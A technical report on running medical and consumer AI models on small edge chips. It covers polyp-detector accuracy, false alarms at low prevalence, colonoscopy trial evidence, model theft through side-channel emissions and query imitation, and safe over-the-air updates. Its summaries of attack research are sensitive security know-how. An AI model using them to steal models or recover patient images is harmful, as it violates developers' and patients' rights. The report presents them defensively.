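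CADe 2.0 is much larger, at about 116 MB, and could not fit on an Edge TPU. Its developers also trained it on more varied images, including ordinary video frames and every enhancement setting, which could also be used to train a small model. They didn't test the changes separately, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement needed larger hardware. The test images came from expert centres and Olympus equipment, so results could be worse in an ordinary clinic using another make of equipment.

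### From selected clips to whole procedures

Doerrich, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *TRUE-Colon*, trained four polyp detectors on selected images or clips and tested them on recordings of entire colonoscopies. More than 85% of the frames in these recordings show no polyp, and many contain instruments, glare or motion blur.

A YOLOv11 detector trained on selected clips found a polyp in 73.5% of the polyp frames in similar clips, but in only 24.0% of those in whole procedures. The other three detectors also did much worse on whole procedures. All four used thresholds that produced false alarms on about 4 to 5% of polyp-free frames.

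Training YOLOv11 on whole procedures raised the figure from 24.0% to 57.3%. This version also did about as well on the selected clips as the version trained on those clips. The poor transfer therefore came largely from the training data, so a developer could reduce it without buying a faster chip.

Although 43% of the polyp frames were missed, every detector trained on whole procedures correctly marked each of the 21 polyps in the lesion-level test at least once. YOLOv11 marked about 16 of them in at least half the frames in which they were visible. It first marked a polyp an average of 57 frames after the polyp appeared, which is almost a second at 60 frames a second. A doctor moving the endoscope quickly could have passed the polyp by then.

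### Why most alarms are false when disease is rare

If a model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%, the share of its flags that are correct depends heavily on what proportion of the images show disease.

| | Half the images show disease | 1% of the images show disease |
|---|---|---|
| Images with disease | 5,000 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 4,500 | 90 |
| False flags | 500 | 990 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 90% | 8.3% |

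This share is the positive predictive value (PPV). If p is the share of images with disease, the general formula is:

PPV = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

The model is equally good in both columns, but the second column has 9,900 healthy images that it can wrongly flag. At 1% prevalence, it would need a specificity of about 99.1% for half of its flags to be correct.

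The RARE25 challenge, described in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026), applied this kind of test to early Barrett's neoplasia. Eleven teams trained models on about 3,100 images and submitted them for testing on more than 26,000 unseen images. To imitate routine examinations, the organisers repeatedly drew samples with 100 healthy images for each one with neoplasia. They set each threshold so that the model found 90% of the neoplasia.

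In these samples, only 3.5% of the best system's flags were correct, or about 28 false flags for each correct one, which implies that it flagged roughly a quarter of the healthy images. On the full test set, where 12% of images showed neoplasia, 32% of its flags were correct. Its AUC on that set was 92%, close to the Edge TPU model's 95%, so a model with a high AUC can still raise a very large number of false alarms.

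Cross-validation was a poor guide to how the second-placed team's model would perform on the organisers' images. The model's AUC averaged 94.6% in cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training images for testing, but fell to 77.1% on a separate set from the organisers. The training images came from two hospitals, while 12 hospitals contributed to the organisers' test sets.

In the examples that Jaspers and colleagues show, every system recognised the obvious, advanced neoplasia, but most missed the subtlest lesions. A developer should therefore report sensitivity for subtle lesions separately.

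The challenge used still images from one Olympus system, and the 100 to 1 ratio is between images, not patients. A prevalence calculation always needs a stated unit. In colonoscopy, for example, half the patients may have an adenoma even though most frames show none.

### False alarms during an examination

A ten-minute recording at 60 frames a second has 36,000 frames. If all of them show healthy tissue and the software wrongly marks 1%, it marks 360 frames, or six seconds of video.

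The effect of 360 falsely marked frames on the doctor depends on how they are distributed. Scattered singly over ten minutes, they would be brief flickers that the doctor might hardly notice, but if they formed twelve marks of half a second each, the doctor could be prompted to stop and look twelve times. Developers should therefore report the number and length of separate false alarms per examination as well as the percentage of falsely marked frames.

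In TRUE-Colon, the 12 procedures in the test set averaged about 41,000 polyp-free frames each. At its matched threshold, the YOLOv11 model trained on whole procedures raised false alarms on 4.3% of these frames, or about 1,750 per procedure. A stricter threshold reduced false alarms to 1.7% of polyp-free frames, but the model then found a polyp in 45.3% of polyp frames, down from 57.3%.

The capsule's false alarms use up battery power and the doctor's reading time. Busia and colleagues assume an eight-hour passage, during which a camera running at 5 frames a second would take 144,000 pictures. At the FP32 model's false-alarm rate, which is 5.3% even after voting, the capsule would send the doctor about 7,600 normal frames. They also assume ten polyps that each stay in view for two minutes, which would give 6,000 pictures of polyps.

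### Adenomas found and missed in colonoscopy trials

According to the review *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*, doctors miss 20 to 26% of adenomas in routine practice, far more than the "up to 3%" quoted at the Virgo demonstration. Tandem trials can measure this miss rate by giving each patient two colonoscopies in a row and checking what the first missed. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Colorectal Cancer Diagnosis* cites two trials in which computer-aided detection (CADe) significantly reduced the miss rate.

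Most trials measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A patient with four adenomas counts the same whether the doctor finds one or all four.

*Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* combined 48 randomised trials with 38,986 patients. Compared with colonoscopy without computer-aided detection, the detection rate was 1.26 times as high with ENDO-AID, 1.18 times with CAD EYE and 1.15 times with GI Genius. If doctors found an adenoma in 40% of patients without the software, a ratio of 1.15 would raise that to 46%. The three products' uncertainty ranges overlap, so their order may be due to chance.

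Several recent trials found that computer-aided detection (CADe) had little or no benefit for adenoma detection. The conference collection *Late‐breaking trials in IBD* includes a trial with 1,373 patients in its main analysis, where the adenoma detection rate was 54.7% with CADe and 53.9% without. The doctors were already finding many adenomas, so there was less room for improvement. They found at least one sessile serrated lesion, a flat growth that can also turn into cancer, in 9.0% of patients with CADe and 6.0% without. The most experienced doctors did not show this increase.

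*Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* reports a trial of the EndoMind system with ten doctors, each with more than ten years' experience. They found adenomas in 34.5% of patients when they used the system and 32.9% when they did not. With 914 patients, the margin of error on this difference is about six percentage points either way. The true effect could therefore be a gain as large as the 7.3 points found in the EAGLE trial of the cloud-based CADDIE, or a small loss.

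Doctors who start from a lower level may benefit more. A meta-analysis of randomised trials, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, supports this. Evidence from routine use is weaker. *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection* compared colonoscopies at a rural American medical centre before and after it introduced CADe. The detection rate rose from 30.1% to 35.8%, but only three doctors took part, and one of them accounted for most of the gain. Because the study was not randomised, changes in the patients or the doctors' habits could also explain the rise.

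### Unneeded removals and extra follow-up

A false mark can lead a doctor to remove harmless tissue, which takes time and carries a small risk of bleeding. In the trial with 1,373 patients, the rate of such removals was 14.7% with CADe and 13.4% without. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the result is also compatible with up to a 50% increase in the odds of an unneeded removal.

Correct marks can also lead to unnecessary follow-up. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, randomised 1,356 people and found that adenoma detection with CADe was not inferior to detection with standard colonoscopy. In an exploratory analysis, detection clearly increased only among people whose stool test had found blood. The additional adenomas were mostly tiny, and under American guidelines they led to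 more frequent follow-up examinations. Most tiny adenomas never become cancer, so some patients would have extra colonoscopies without benefit.

Guideline panels were cautious in 2025 for this reason. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against computer-aided detection (CADe), and an international panel writing in the *BMJ* issued a weak recommendation against its routine use.

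### When doctors come to rely on the software

A doctor who gets used to the marks may search less carefully without them. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

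The study was observational, so a change in the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, it is almost as large as the gain from CADDIE in the EAGLE trial. A hospital could then do worse during a breakdown than it did before it bought the software.

Local processing prevents only network failures, so a hospital with a local device should still prepare for other failures by having its doctors perform some colonoscopies without the software and checking their detection rates.

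### Which results apply to small local hardware

ENDO-AID, CAD EYE and GI Genius run on processing units in the examination room. Their positive trials are therefore evidence for local processing in general, but not for an Edge TPU, because a mains-powered unit can hold a larger processor and isn't limited to 2 watts. A hospital that wants to rely on a trial should ask the maker whether the device it sells has the same processor and model version as the one in the trial.

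Ribeiro (2021) measured some of the accuracy lost in adapting a model to small hardware. In *Exploiting Quantization in Convolutional Neural Networks for Polyp Detection on GPUs*, he converted a polyp detector from FP32 to 8 bits on a graphics card. The share of polyps found fell from 87.6% to 85.6% on one public set of images and from 76.0% to 74.5% on another. The difference between the two sets was more than 11 points in both versions, several times the drop from the conversion.

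Limited memory can also reduce accuracy only slightly, at least on an easy test. Busia and colleagues compared their network with one that had nearly three times as many weights and was too large for the capsule's memory limit. The larger network scored 98.5% on the selected images and the smaller one 98.1%. Reducing the images from 224 by 224 to 128 by 128 pixels cut the calculations by two thirds and lowered accuracy only slightly, but reducing them further to 64 by 64 lowered accuracy significantly. Harder images might show a bigger advantage for the larger network, as they did for CADe 2.0.

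Large models also produce many false alarms when a disease is rare. The winning system in RARE25 combined the outputs of 40 networks, half of them large transformers, and would be far too big for an Edge TPU. More than 96% of its flags were still wrong at realistic prevalence, so more computing power alone did not solve the problem. A model small enough for the Edge TPU may do even worse.

If the team runs the release test on recordings of whole, unselected procedures, comparing the original model with the compiled file can also separate the two kinds of limit. Lesions that only the compiled file misses result from the conversion and the chip. For lesions that both miss, the developers need better training images, or a larger model if they can show on a server that one would find them. The team should also compare the false alarms from both versions, because a change in threshold can mask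 a loss of sensitivity by increasing the number of alarms.

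## Protecting a model and its inputs when others hold the device

A company that sells a device with a model inside gives every buyer a copy of the model, and some buyers may try to extract it. Model extraction means recovering a model's structure, weights or behaviour without the owner's consent. The easiest method is to copy the model file. If the maker has blocked access to the file, an attacker can train an imitation on the device's outputs. The hardest method is to use a side channel, which is information that a chip leaks through its physical behaviour, such as its power use or electromagnetic emissions. A side channel can also reveal the images that the chip is processing.

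Stealing a model and stealing images require different access. A model thief can buy a device and work on it at home for months. Someone who wants a patient's images needs access to the hospital's own device while it is processing them.

### Copying the model file

A compiled Edge TPU model is a file of a few megabytes. If the maker hasn't encrypted it, anyone who can read the device's storage can copy the file and run it on another Edge TPU without knowing how the model works.

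Google has not published the Edge TPU's instruction format, so a model compiled for it is hard to alter or to move to another brand of chip. A phone app may instead contain an ordinary TensorFlow Lite file, whose format is public. Anyone who downloads the app can then read the model's layers and weights with the same tools that developers use.

### Training an imitation on the device's answers

A thief who can't copy the model file can still feed images to the device, save its answers and use them as labels to train a new model. Labels for medical images are expensive because a doctor has to mark each lesion and a pathologist may have to confirm it. The device provides labels for free, but some of them will be wrong.

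A device that handles 60 images a second can answer 5.2 million queries a day without its maker knowing. If a server allowed each account 10,000 queries a day, one account would need 518 days to send that many.

The thief also needs suitable images, since unrelated photographs reveal little about how a polyp detector treats a flat lesion. Public collections of endoscopy images make suitable ones easier to get. A unit that only draws rectangles on a screen reveals less about its model than one that also reports a score for each rectangle.

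Some methods calculate a network's exact weights from its outputs. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), these methods work only on relatively small or simple networks that calculate with very precise numbers, typically 64-bit floating-point numbers. The Edge TPU's coarse 8-bit outputs would probably hide the small changes these methods depend on.

### Recovering the architecture of a Coral model

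*TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) recovered a model's hyperparameters from the Edge TPU's emissions. These are settings that determine how the model is built, such as the type of each layer, the number of filters and the activation function.

The researchers removed the fan and heat sink from a Coral Dev Board so that they could place a sensitive probe directly over the chip. A motorised table positioned the probe, a high-end oscilloscope recorded the signal, and further equipment aligned the recordings. The attacker has to feed in images of a known size and be able to run other models on the same kind of board, but doesn't need to see the model's outputs.

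The attack recovers one layer at a time. For the first layer, the team ran each of 5,528 possible configurations on the board and compared its emissions with those of the unknown model. They set that layer to the best match and repeated the process for the next. Testing two layers together would have required about 31 million combinations.

Each layer takes about three hours, so MobileNet V1, with 28 layers, would take three and a half days, and EfficientDet-Lite0, with 242 layers, would take about a month. Testing the most likely configurations first could shorten these times.

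Kurian and colleagues tested 18 vision networks, including classifiers, object detectors and models that estimate a person's pose. On average, they correctly recovered 99.91% of a network's settings. They made no errors on 14 of the networks. In MobileNet V2, they got one of 308 settings wrong, finding 963 outputs in a layer that had 965.

The 99.91% figure leaves out part of the architecture. In 17 of the 18 networks, some layers combine the outputs of two earlier layers. The emissions show that such a layer exists, but not where its second input comes from. For layers that add their inputs, the team could find the source by setting the weights of earlier layers to zero, which would be difficult on a locked product. This method failed for layers that place their inputs side by side. In the tests, the team assumed the attacker would guess these connections correctly.

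The attack also doesn't recover any weights. NC State's press release, *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, correctly says the team stole hyperparameters, but then claims the technique could "recreate a stolen AI model with 99.91% accuracy". That percentage describes how closely the stolen layer settings matched the originals. Without trained weights, a network with the right layers can't detect polyps, so the thief would still have to collect images and train it.

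The architecture of many Coral products is hardly secret, because developers often choose a published network such as MobileNet. Most of the product's value is then in the weights. Exposing the architecture does more harm to a company that designed its own network. Knowing the architecture also gives an attacker the starting point for an attack on the weights.

### Recovering weights from emissions

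A chip uses slightly more power when more of its stored bits change. Suppose a running total is 12, the next input is 5 and the weight is unknown. A weight of 2 would bring the total to 22 and change three bits, while a weight of 3 would bring it to 27 and change four. One measurement is too noisy to distinguish these cases, but an attacker can repeat it with many known inputs. The correct weight is the one whose predicted bit changes best match the measurements.

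Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, used this method on two NVIDIA Jetson boards, small computers with graphics processors. They ran versions of the classifier EfficientNet-B0 with random weights instead of trained ones. They recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers on the Jetson Nano and 316 from the first layer on the newer Jetson Orin Nano.

Collecting the recordings took ten days on the Nano and one day on the Orin Nano. Calculating each 16-bit weight then took six minutes. EfficientNet-B0 has about 5.3 million parameters, so calculating them all would take one computer about 60 years. An attacker can divide the work among many computers, and Horvath and colleagues think a well-funded company or state could recover a full model.

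In the deeper layers of an 8-bit model, the Orin Nano adds four products in one step. An attacker may then have to guess four weights together, which raises the number of possibilities from 256 to 4.3 billion. The attacker could avoid this by choosing inputs that make three of the products zero, but the team had not shown that this works in deep layers.

*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) attacked the Orin Nano's specialised matrix units, which large networks commonly use. Using chosen inputs, the researchers recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network. By combining several signals from each recording, they recovered one weight with just over 10,000 recordings. They contrast their method with the millions of recordings that BarraCUDA needed in its worst case, but BarraCUDA averaged 300,000 for 8-bit weights. *Kraken* gives both 100,000 and 300,000 as its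 own average.

*Kraken* also describes an exploratory test in which an antenna picked up emissions that depended on the model's weights from a desktop graphics card a metre away, through glass. This does not show that a thief could copy a model from across a room, because recovering the weights is much harder than detecting that a signal depends on them.

### Why nobody has yet copied a whole trained model this way

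Qaiss and colleagues know of no side-channel attack that has recovered every layer of a realistic trained model from an edge device. They simulated such an attack under ideal conditions, with no measurement noise, and counted how many recordings an attacker would need to make a copy as accurate as the original.

| Network | Layers to recover | Weights | Recordings needed without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
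| Small image classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

ResNet-18 has only slightly more weights than VGG-11 but needed at least ten times as many recordings, so the number of layers matters more than the number of weights. As data passes through a trained network, it becomes less varied, and many values become zero. A weight that is always multiplied by zero does not affect the emissions. BarraCUDA used random weights, which avoided much of this difficulty.

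With a realistic amount of noise, recovering even the first layer of a model took more than ten million simulated recordings. The attack on ResNet-18 failed even without noise, after computing costs had passed $5,000.

The simulations used 16-bit decimals, which sometimes round away the effect of a small weight. An Edge TPU adds its products exactly, so an attacker wouldn't face that problem. The loss of variety in deeper layers comes from the network itself and would probably remain.

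Stealing only part of a model can still be useful. Qaiss and colleagues kept the early layers they had recovered and retrained the rest. The more layers they had recovered, the fewer labelled images they needed to match the original model's accuracy. A company with few images of a rare lesion could benefit from such a partial copy.

### Recovering the images a device is processing

Emissions also depend on the data that a model receives. *I Know What You See* (2018) reports an early experiment in which researchers recovered pictures of handwritten digits from the power use of a neural-network accelerator. They could separate the digit from its background without preparation, and recovered more detail if they had first studied how power use varied with known pixels.

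In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues (2026) at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology reconstructed input images from the emissions of a Coral Edge TPU. They recorded the emissions while the chip processed known images, then used a generative neural network to turn new recordings into pictures. The attack worked with different model architectures. The researchers name medical images among the sensitive data that edge devices process.

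This weakens one of the privacy arguments for local processing, because the chip still emits information about a hospital's data even if the data never leaves the building. But a generative network can add plausible detail missing from the original, so a convincing reconstruction isn't necessarily accurate. A blurred image of a patient's colon also reveals less about the patient than the name shown beside it on the screen.

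*Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions* (2025) describes an attack that predicts a private attribute of the input directly from the device's emissions, so an attacker may not need the image itself. Such an attack on an endoscopy unit could reveal whether the model had found a lesion.

*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) reports recovering the prompts and answers of a small language model from the emissions of a Raspberry Pi 5. The model ran on the Pi's CPU, so the result doesn't show how much a Coral NPU would leak, but it is still a reason to test any board that processes private conversations.

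### What a thief gains

The most obvious reason to steal a model is to make a rival product more cheaply. For a consumer camera, the thief may only have to put the copied model into a new case. A manufacturer that steals a medical model, such as a polyp detector, avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for trials, because a regulator will ask for test results and an account of how the company developed its software.

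A thief who knows the weights can also work out how to fool the model. Take a simple detector that multiplies each of 300,000 pixel values by a weight and adds the products. Suppose changing any one value by one brightness level moves the score by one millionth. Raising or lowering every value by one level at random moves the score by about 0.0005, because the changes mostly cancel out. An attacker who knows the weights can choose every change to lower the score, reducing it by 0.3. That could take a polyp's score from 0.7 to 0.4 and stop the detector from marking it, although the picture would look the same to a doctor.

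Real networks are more complicated, but an attacker who has the weights can still calculate how the score responds to each pixel, make a small change, recalculate and repeat. Qaiss and colleagues limited the changes to 5 of 255 brightness levels and prepared them on partly stolen models. The more layers they had stolen, the more often the altered images also fooled the original model.

An attacker could use this against an endoscopy unit only by altering the video between the endoscope and the model. Anyone with that much access could more easily freeze the picture or switch off the marks. A security camera is easier to target, because a burglar could wear a printed pattern in front of it. The pattern would have to work at different distances and in different light, which is harder than changing pixels in a file.

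A stolen model may also reveal information about its training data. Models are often more confident about images from their training set than about new ones, so an attacker who has a patient's image can try to find out whether it was used in training. This attack is called membership inference. TPUXtract lists it among the attacks that model theft makes easier, but does not test it. A developer that trains on patient videos should test how vulnerable the model is to this attack before release.

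### How likely each attack is

The ratings below are judgements based on the effort and the reward, not on counts of real thefts.

| Attack | Endoscopy unit in a hospital | Consumer camera |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the model file | Possible, because a rival can buy a used unit or bribe a technician | Likely if the model is valuable, because anyone can buy a camera and open it |
| Training an imitation | Possible, especially if the unit reports scores | Possible, but free object detectors make it less worthwhile |
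| Recovering weights from emissions | Unlikely, because it takes specialists and still yields only part of a model | Very unlikely, because training a new model would usually be cheaper |
| Recovering images from emissions | Unlikely, because the images are already on a screen and often on a recorder | Unlikely, because the attacker has to get close to someone else's camera |

A hospital should therefore protect its recordings and video connections before it worries about emissions. It should also wipe a unit before selling it or sending it for repair.

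### Encrypted storage and secure boot

Encryption makes a copied file useless without the key. The maker can store the key in a part of the main processor that software cannot read directly. The device decrypts the file once, at startup. At 100 MB a second, decrypting a 7 MB model would take 0.07 seconds, a negligible delay.

The processor has to decrypt the model before using it, so an attacker who controls the processor can read the model from memory. Secure boot makes this harder. When the device starts, a program fixed in the chip checks the maker's digital signature on the next program before running it, and each program then checks the one after it. This prevents a thief from starting the device with software that copies the model, though a bug in the maker's own programs may still let an attacker in. The same signatures can protect updates. The maker has to guard its signing key for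 as long as the product is in use, and close any service ports that let someone read the memory.

On Coral boards, the accelerator is a separate chip, so the decrypted weights have to travel to it. The USB Accelerator is the most exposed, because anyone can unplug it and put recording equipment on the link. A module soldered inside a sealed case is better protected.

Encryption and secure boot don't block side-channel attacks, because the accelerator still has to calculate with the real weights. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) cites a successful attack on an AMD accelerator whose hardware designs were encrypted. TPUXtract requires the attacker to run test models. Secure boot would prevent that on the stolen device, but the attacker could use an identical board bought separately.

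### Protected areas and memory-safe hardware

A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor that other software, including the operating system, cannot read. A model inside it stays secret even if an attacker takes over the operating system. But the Edge TPU is outside the main processor, so a model that runs entirely in the protected area cannot use the accelerator.

The developer could protect only the final layers. This suits the Edge TPU compiler, which already allows the end of a model to run on the main processor. The thief would get the early layers without the part that turns their results into an answer, but the simulations by Qaiss and colleagues showed that those early layers are still a useful starting point for training a copy.

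Google has said it is designing the Coral NPU to support CHERI, a technology that limits what each part of a program can reach in memory. Normally, a program finds data through a memory address, and a bug can make it read past the end of the data it was meant to use. CHERI attaches limits to each address, and the processor checks them whenever the program uses the address. A bug in the program that decodes video would be much less likely to expose the model or a patient's images.

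Storing CHERI's limits roughly doubles the memory each address needs, and developers have to recompile their software. CHERI does not protect against a probe held over the chip. Chip makers can change the Coral NPU design, so buyers should ask whether a particular chip includes CHERI.

### What it costs to hide the weights

Many side-channel defences change the order of calculations or mix the data with random numbers. According to Kurian and colleagues, these defences need changes to the hardware, the compiler or the instructions, which an Edge TPU's owner can't make. The chip also can't run a conditional instruction such as "if this number is 1, use the second set of weights".

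Their own defence works on an unmodified Edge TPU. During training, they create several versions of a layer with different weights but similar accuracy. For each image, the device randomly chooses one version of each protected layer. The attacker's measurements then come from a mixture of weights, which makes them harder to match to a single guess about the weights.

Because the chip cannot choose between versions of a convolutional layer directly, it must run all of them. It multiplies the chosen version's result by 1 and the others by 0, then adds the results. This extra computation is the main reason for the slowdown. The table shows some of the measurements from a Coral Dev Board.

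| Network | Protection | Time per image | File size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | Two versions of both layers | 2.2 to 7.5 ms | 0.49 to 1.11 MB | 96.6% to 97.2% |
| Small image classifier | Two versions of all convolutional and dense layers | 2.2 to 5.7 ms | 1.13 to 2.33 MB | 72.4% to 71.9% |
| EfficientNet-EdgeTPU-S | Three versions of the first two layers | 19.5 to 62.0 ms | 5.46 to 5.69 MB | 87.4% to 87.1% |

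The protected EfficientNet processes 16 images a second, down from 51 without protection. A polyp detector with the same slowdown would skip almost three out of four frames in 60-frame-per-second video.

The team measured leakage with a statistical test that compares emissions for one fixed input with those for random inputs. A score above 4.5 means the test can detect a difference. In the digit classifier, the defence reduced the second layer's highest score from 312 to 101, but the first layer's only from 155 to 152. The defence hides the weights but not the input, which the first layer works on directly. The defence would therefore do little against the Karlsruhe attack.

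With eight versions of each layer and stronger pressure to make them different, most of the second layer's scores fell below 4.5, but the first layer's still reached 42. This test used 20,000 recordings, and the earlier one used 100,000. The score grows with the square root of the number of recordings, so five times as many would make it about 2.2 times as high. An attacker with enough time to make more recordings could therefore still detect a signal.

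Other defences are less well tested. TPUXtract suggests adding dummy calculations to hide from the attacker where one layer ends and the next begins, but reports no measurements of the overhead. Metal shielding weakens the emissions, though an attacker who owns the device can remove it. When Horvath and colleagues reported BarraCUDA to NVIDIA, the company advised users to prevent physical access. In a hospital, a locked cabinet and a seal that shows if someone has opened the unit are cheap ways to follow that advice, but they don't protect a device that the attacker has bought.

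### Proving that a rival copied the model

A watermark can help a developer prove that a model was stolen. The developer trains the model to give prearranged answers to a set of secret test images. If a rival's product gives the same answers, it probably contains a copy. For a detector that answers only "lesion" or "no lesion", an unrelated model that gave each answer half the time would have about a one-in-a-million chance of matching 20 prearranged answers.

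The developer must choose test images that no endoscope would produce, so that the watermark cannot affect a patient. The developer should also check the model's answers to these images on the finished device, because conversion to 8 bits may change some answers. An imitation trained on ordinary endoscopy images may not inherit the watermark, since the thief never queried the model with the secret test images. Watermarking also does not prevent patient images from leaking.

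### Keeping part of the model on a server

The maker can run the first layers on the device and the rest on a server, so that no buyer has the whole model. The device then needs a reliable connection again, and avoiding that need was the main reason for running the model locally.

Splitting the network can also increase the amount of data to send. The standard MobileNetV2 takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 values, and its first layer outputs about 401,000. Sending these outputs uncompressed as 8-bit numbers 60 times a second would take 193 million bits a second, over ten times the rate of the compressed endoscopy video. Splitting the network near its end reduces the traffic but leaves most of the model on the device.

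If the whole model runs on a server, customers don't receive the weights, but they can still query the model and use its answers to train an imitation. *Kraken* points out that the operator can limit the number of queries or make the answers less precise.

A simple limit on queries works poorly for video. An examination room that performs ten 25-minute procedures a day produces 900,000 frames at 60 frames a second, so any limit that allows normal work also lets a thief make many queries. The operator would have to look for unusual use as well, such as unrelated still images instead of the continuous video of a real examination.

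## Updating and withdrawing models on devices in the field

A company that runs a model on its own server can replace a faulty version in minutes, and every user gets the new one with the next query. If the model runs on 10,000 devices in the field, the company has to replace each copy on a machine it doesn't control. Some devices are switched off, offline, out of storage, or running software too old for the new model. Some owners also refuse updates. For example, a hospital may have just tested the current version with its own endoscopes and not want to repeat the work.

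Each obstacle has a partial remedy. A technician can update an offline device from a USB stick. At the factory, the maker can reserve storage for later updates, and it can compile the new model for an older runtime. A hospital that refuses a new model may still accept a security fix that leaves the old model unchanged. These remedies require staff and testing, and some devices will still keep the old version.

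### Installing an update safely

The worst result of an over-the-air update is a device with no working version to run. A common design avoids this by dividing the storage into two slots, so that the device runs from one while it writes the update into the other.

| Step | What the device does | What could happen without this step |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Checks the maker's digital signature on the whole package | An attacker installs a different model |
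| Compatibility | Compares its hardware and software versions with the list in the package | The device installs a model that it can't run |
| Second slot | Writes the package into the unused slot and checks its hash | A power cut destroys the only working copy |
| Self-test | Runs stored inputs through the new model and compares the answers | A damaged model goes into use |
| Switch | Changes one small setting that selects the slot to start from | The device starts with a mixture of old and new files |
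| Automatic return | Starts the old slot again if the new software doesn't confirm that it works | A technician has to visit the device |
| Version block | Refuses any package below a minimum version number | An attacker reinstalls an old version with a known security hole |

For the self-test, the maker can reuse the 200 close-call inputs from the pre-release test, along with the answers the new file should give. An endoscopy unit should also wait until no examination is in progress before it switches to the new file.

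Automatically returning to the previous version can conflict with blocking older versions. Suppose a device runs version 12, and version 13 fixes a security hole. If the device raises its minimum version to 13 as soon as it installs the update, and version 13 then fails to start, the device can't return to version 12. It should raise the minimum only after version 13 has started and passed its tests. If the maker later finds that version 13's model misses more lesions than version 12's, it can release version 14 with the old model and the security fix.

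A model that fits in the Edge TPU's memory is only about 7 MB, so two copies take up little of the Dev Board's 8 GB of built-in storage. The board's 2019 system package is much larger, at 541 MB according to Google Coral's *Software downloads*. At 10 megabits per second, the model would take about 6 seconds to download and the system package about 7 minutes.

Coral instructs Dev Board users to update individual packages with apt-get, the standard installer of the Debian operating system, which overwrites the old files. If a board then fails to start, someone has to insert a memory card with a recovery file. This is reasonable for a developer with one board, but a company with boards in 500 hospitals needs a two-slot system, which keeps the old version in one slot while installing the new one in the other.

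### Why the model, the image preparation and the runtime change together

A model file works properly only with the program that prepares its images and interprets its output. Suppose the old model takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and the new one takes values from −1 to 1. If the maker replaces only the model, the old program will still send values from 0 to 1. Black pixels, sent as 0, are mid-grey on the new model's scale, so the whole picture will be too pale. The device won't report an error, because the array is still the right size.

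The alarm threshold can cause a similar problem. If the new model scores most polyps at 0.4 where the old one scored them at 0.6, a threshold of 0.5 will suppress most of the marks, even if the new model separates polyps from healthy tissue better.

Runtime mismatches are more likely to cause a visible failure. According to Google Coral's *Build Coral for your platform*, the Edge TPU runtime, the TensorFlow Lite runtime and Coral's Python library must all come from the same version of TensorFlow. If they don't, the model may fail to load. Updating the Linux kernel can also disable an accelerator card, because the card's driver has to match the kernel.

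The device maker should put the model, the code that prepares its input, the threshold and the runtime into one signed package and test them together. If an update fails, the device must restore the whole previous package, because running an old model with new preparation code is also risky. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (Muthu, 2026) recommends treating the whole chain from sensor to application as one system and demonstrating, before a product ships, that it can return to the old version. Muthu works for Advantech, which makes industrial computers, and bases the advice on published work rather than new measurements.

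### A faulty update that stopped 8.5 million computers

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a new data file to Windows computers that ran its protection software. The file relied on 21 input values, but the program already on the computers supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that the fault affected 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations.

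CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the computers that had crashed could no longer start normally, so they could not download the correction. Someone had to start them in a recovery mode and delete the file, often by hand.

CrowdStrike's file contained detection rules rather than a neural network, and the computers were not edge accelerators, but a model update also supplies new data to a program already on the device. CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages but sent data files like this one to all its customers at once. A team that regards a model as "only data" could make the same mistake. Automatically restoring the previous file would have let many of the computers recover by themselves.

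### How many devices should update first

In a staged release, the maker updates a small group of devices, waits, and continues only if they work properly. The group has to be large enough for a rare fault to appear. If a fault affects a share p of devices at random, the chance of at least one case among n updated devices is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fault affects a proportion p of devices, and p is 0.002 (1 in 500), a group of about 1,500 devices has a 95% chance of including at least one with the fault. The group size n must be large enough that 0.998^n is 0.05 or less, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.998). A quick approximation is 3 / p.

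The table shows how this works in a fleet of 10,000 devices.

| Devices updated so far | Chance of at least one case | Expected number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4% | 0.04 |
| 200 | 33% | 0.4 |
| 1,500 | 95% | 3 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 20 |

Updating 20 devices first would almost certainly expose a fault like CrowdStrike's, which crashed nearly every computer that loaded the file, but would probably miss a fault that affects 1 device in 500. If the maker stops the update after 1,500 devices, about three will have the rarer fault, instead of 20 across the whole fleet.

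A maker with only 600 endoscopy units has a 70% chance of seeing the fault even if it updates every unit, so it can't reach 95%. Makers with small fleets therefore depend more on testing before release.

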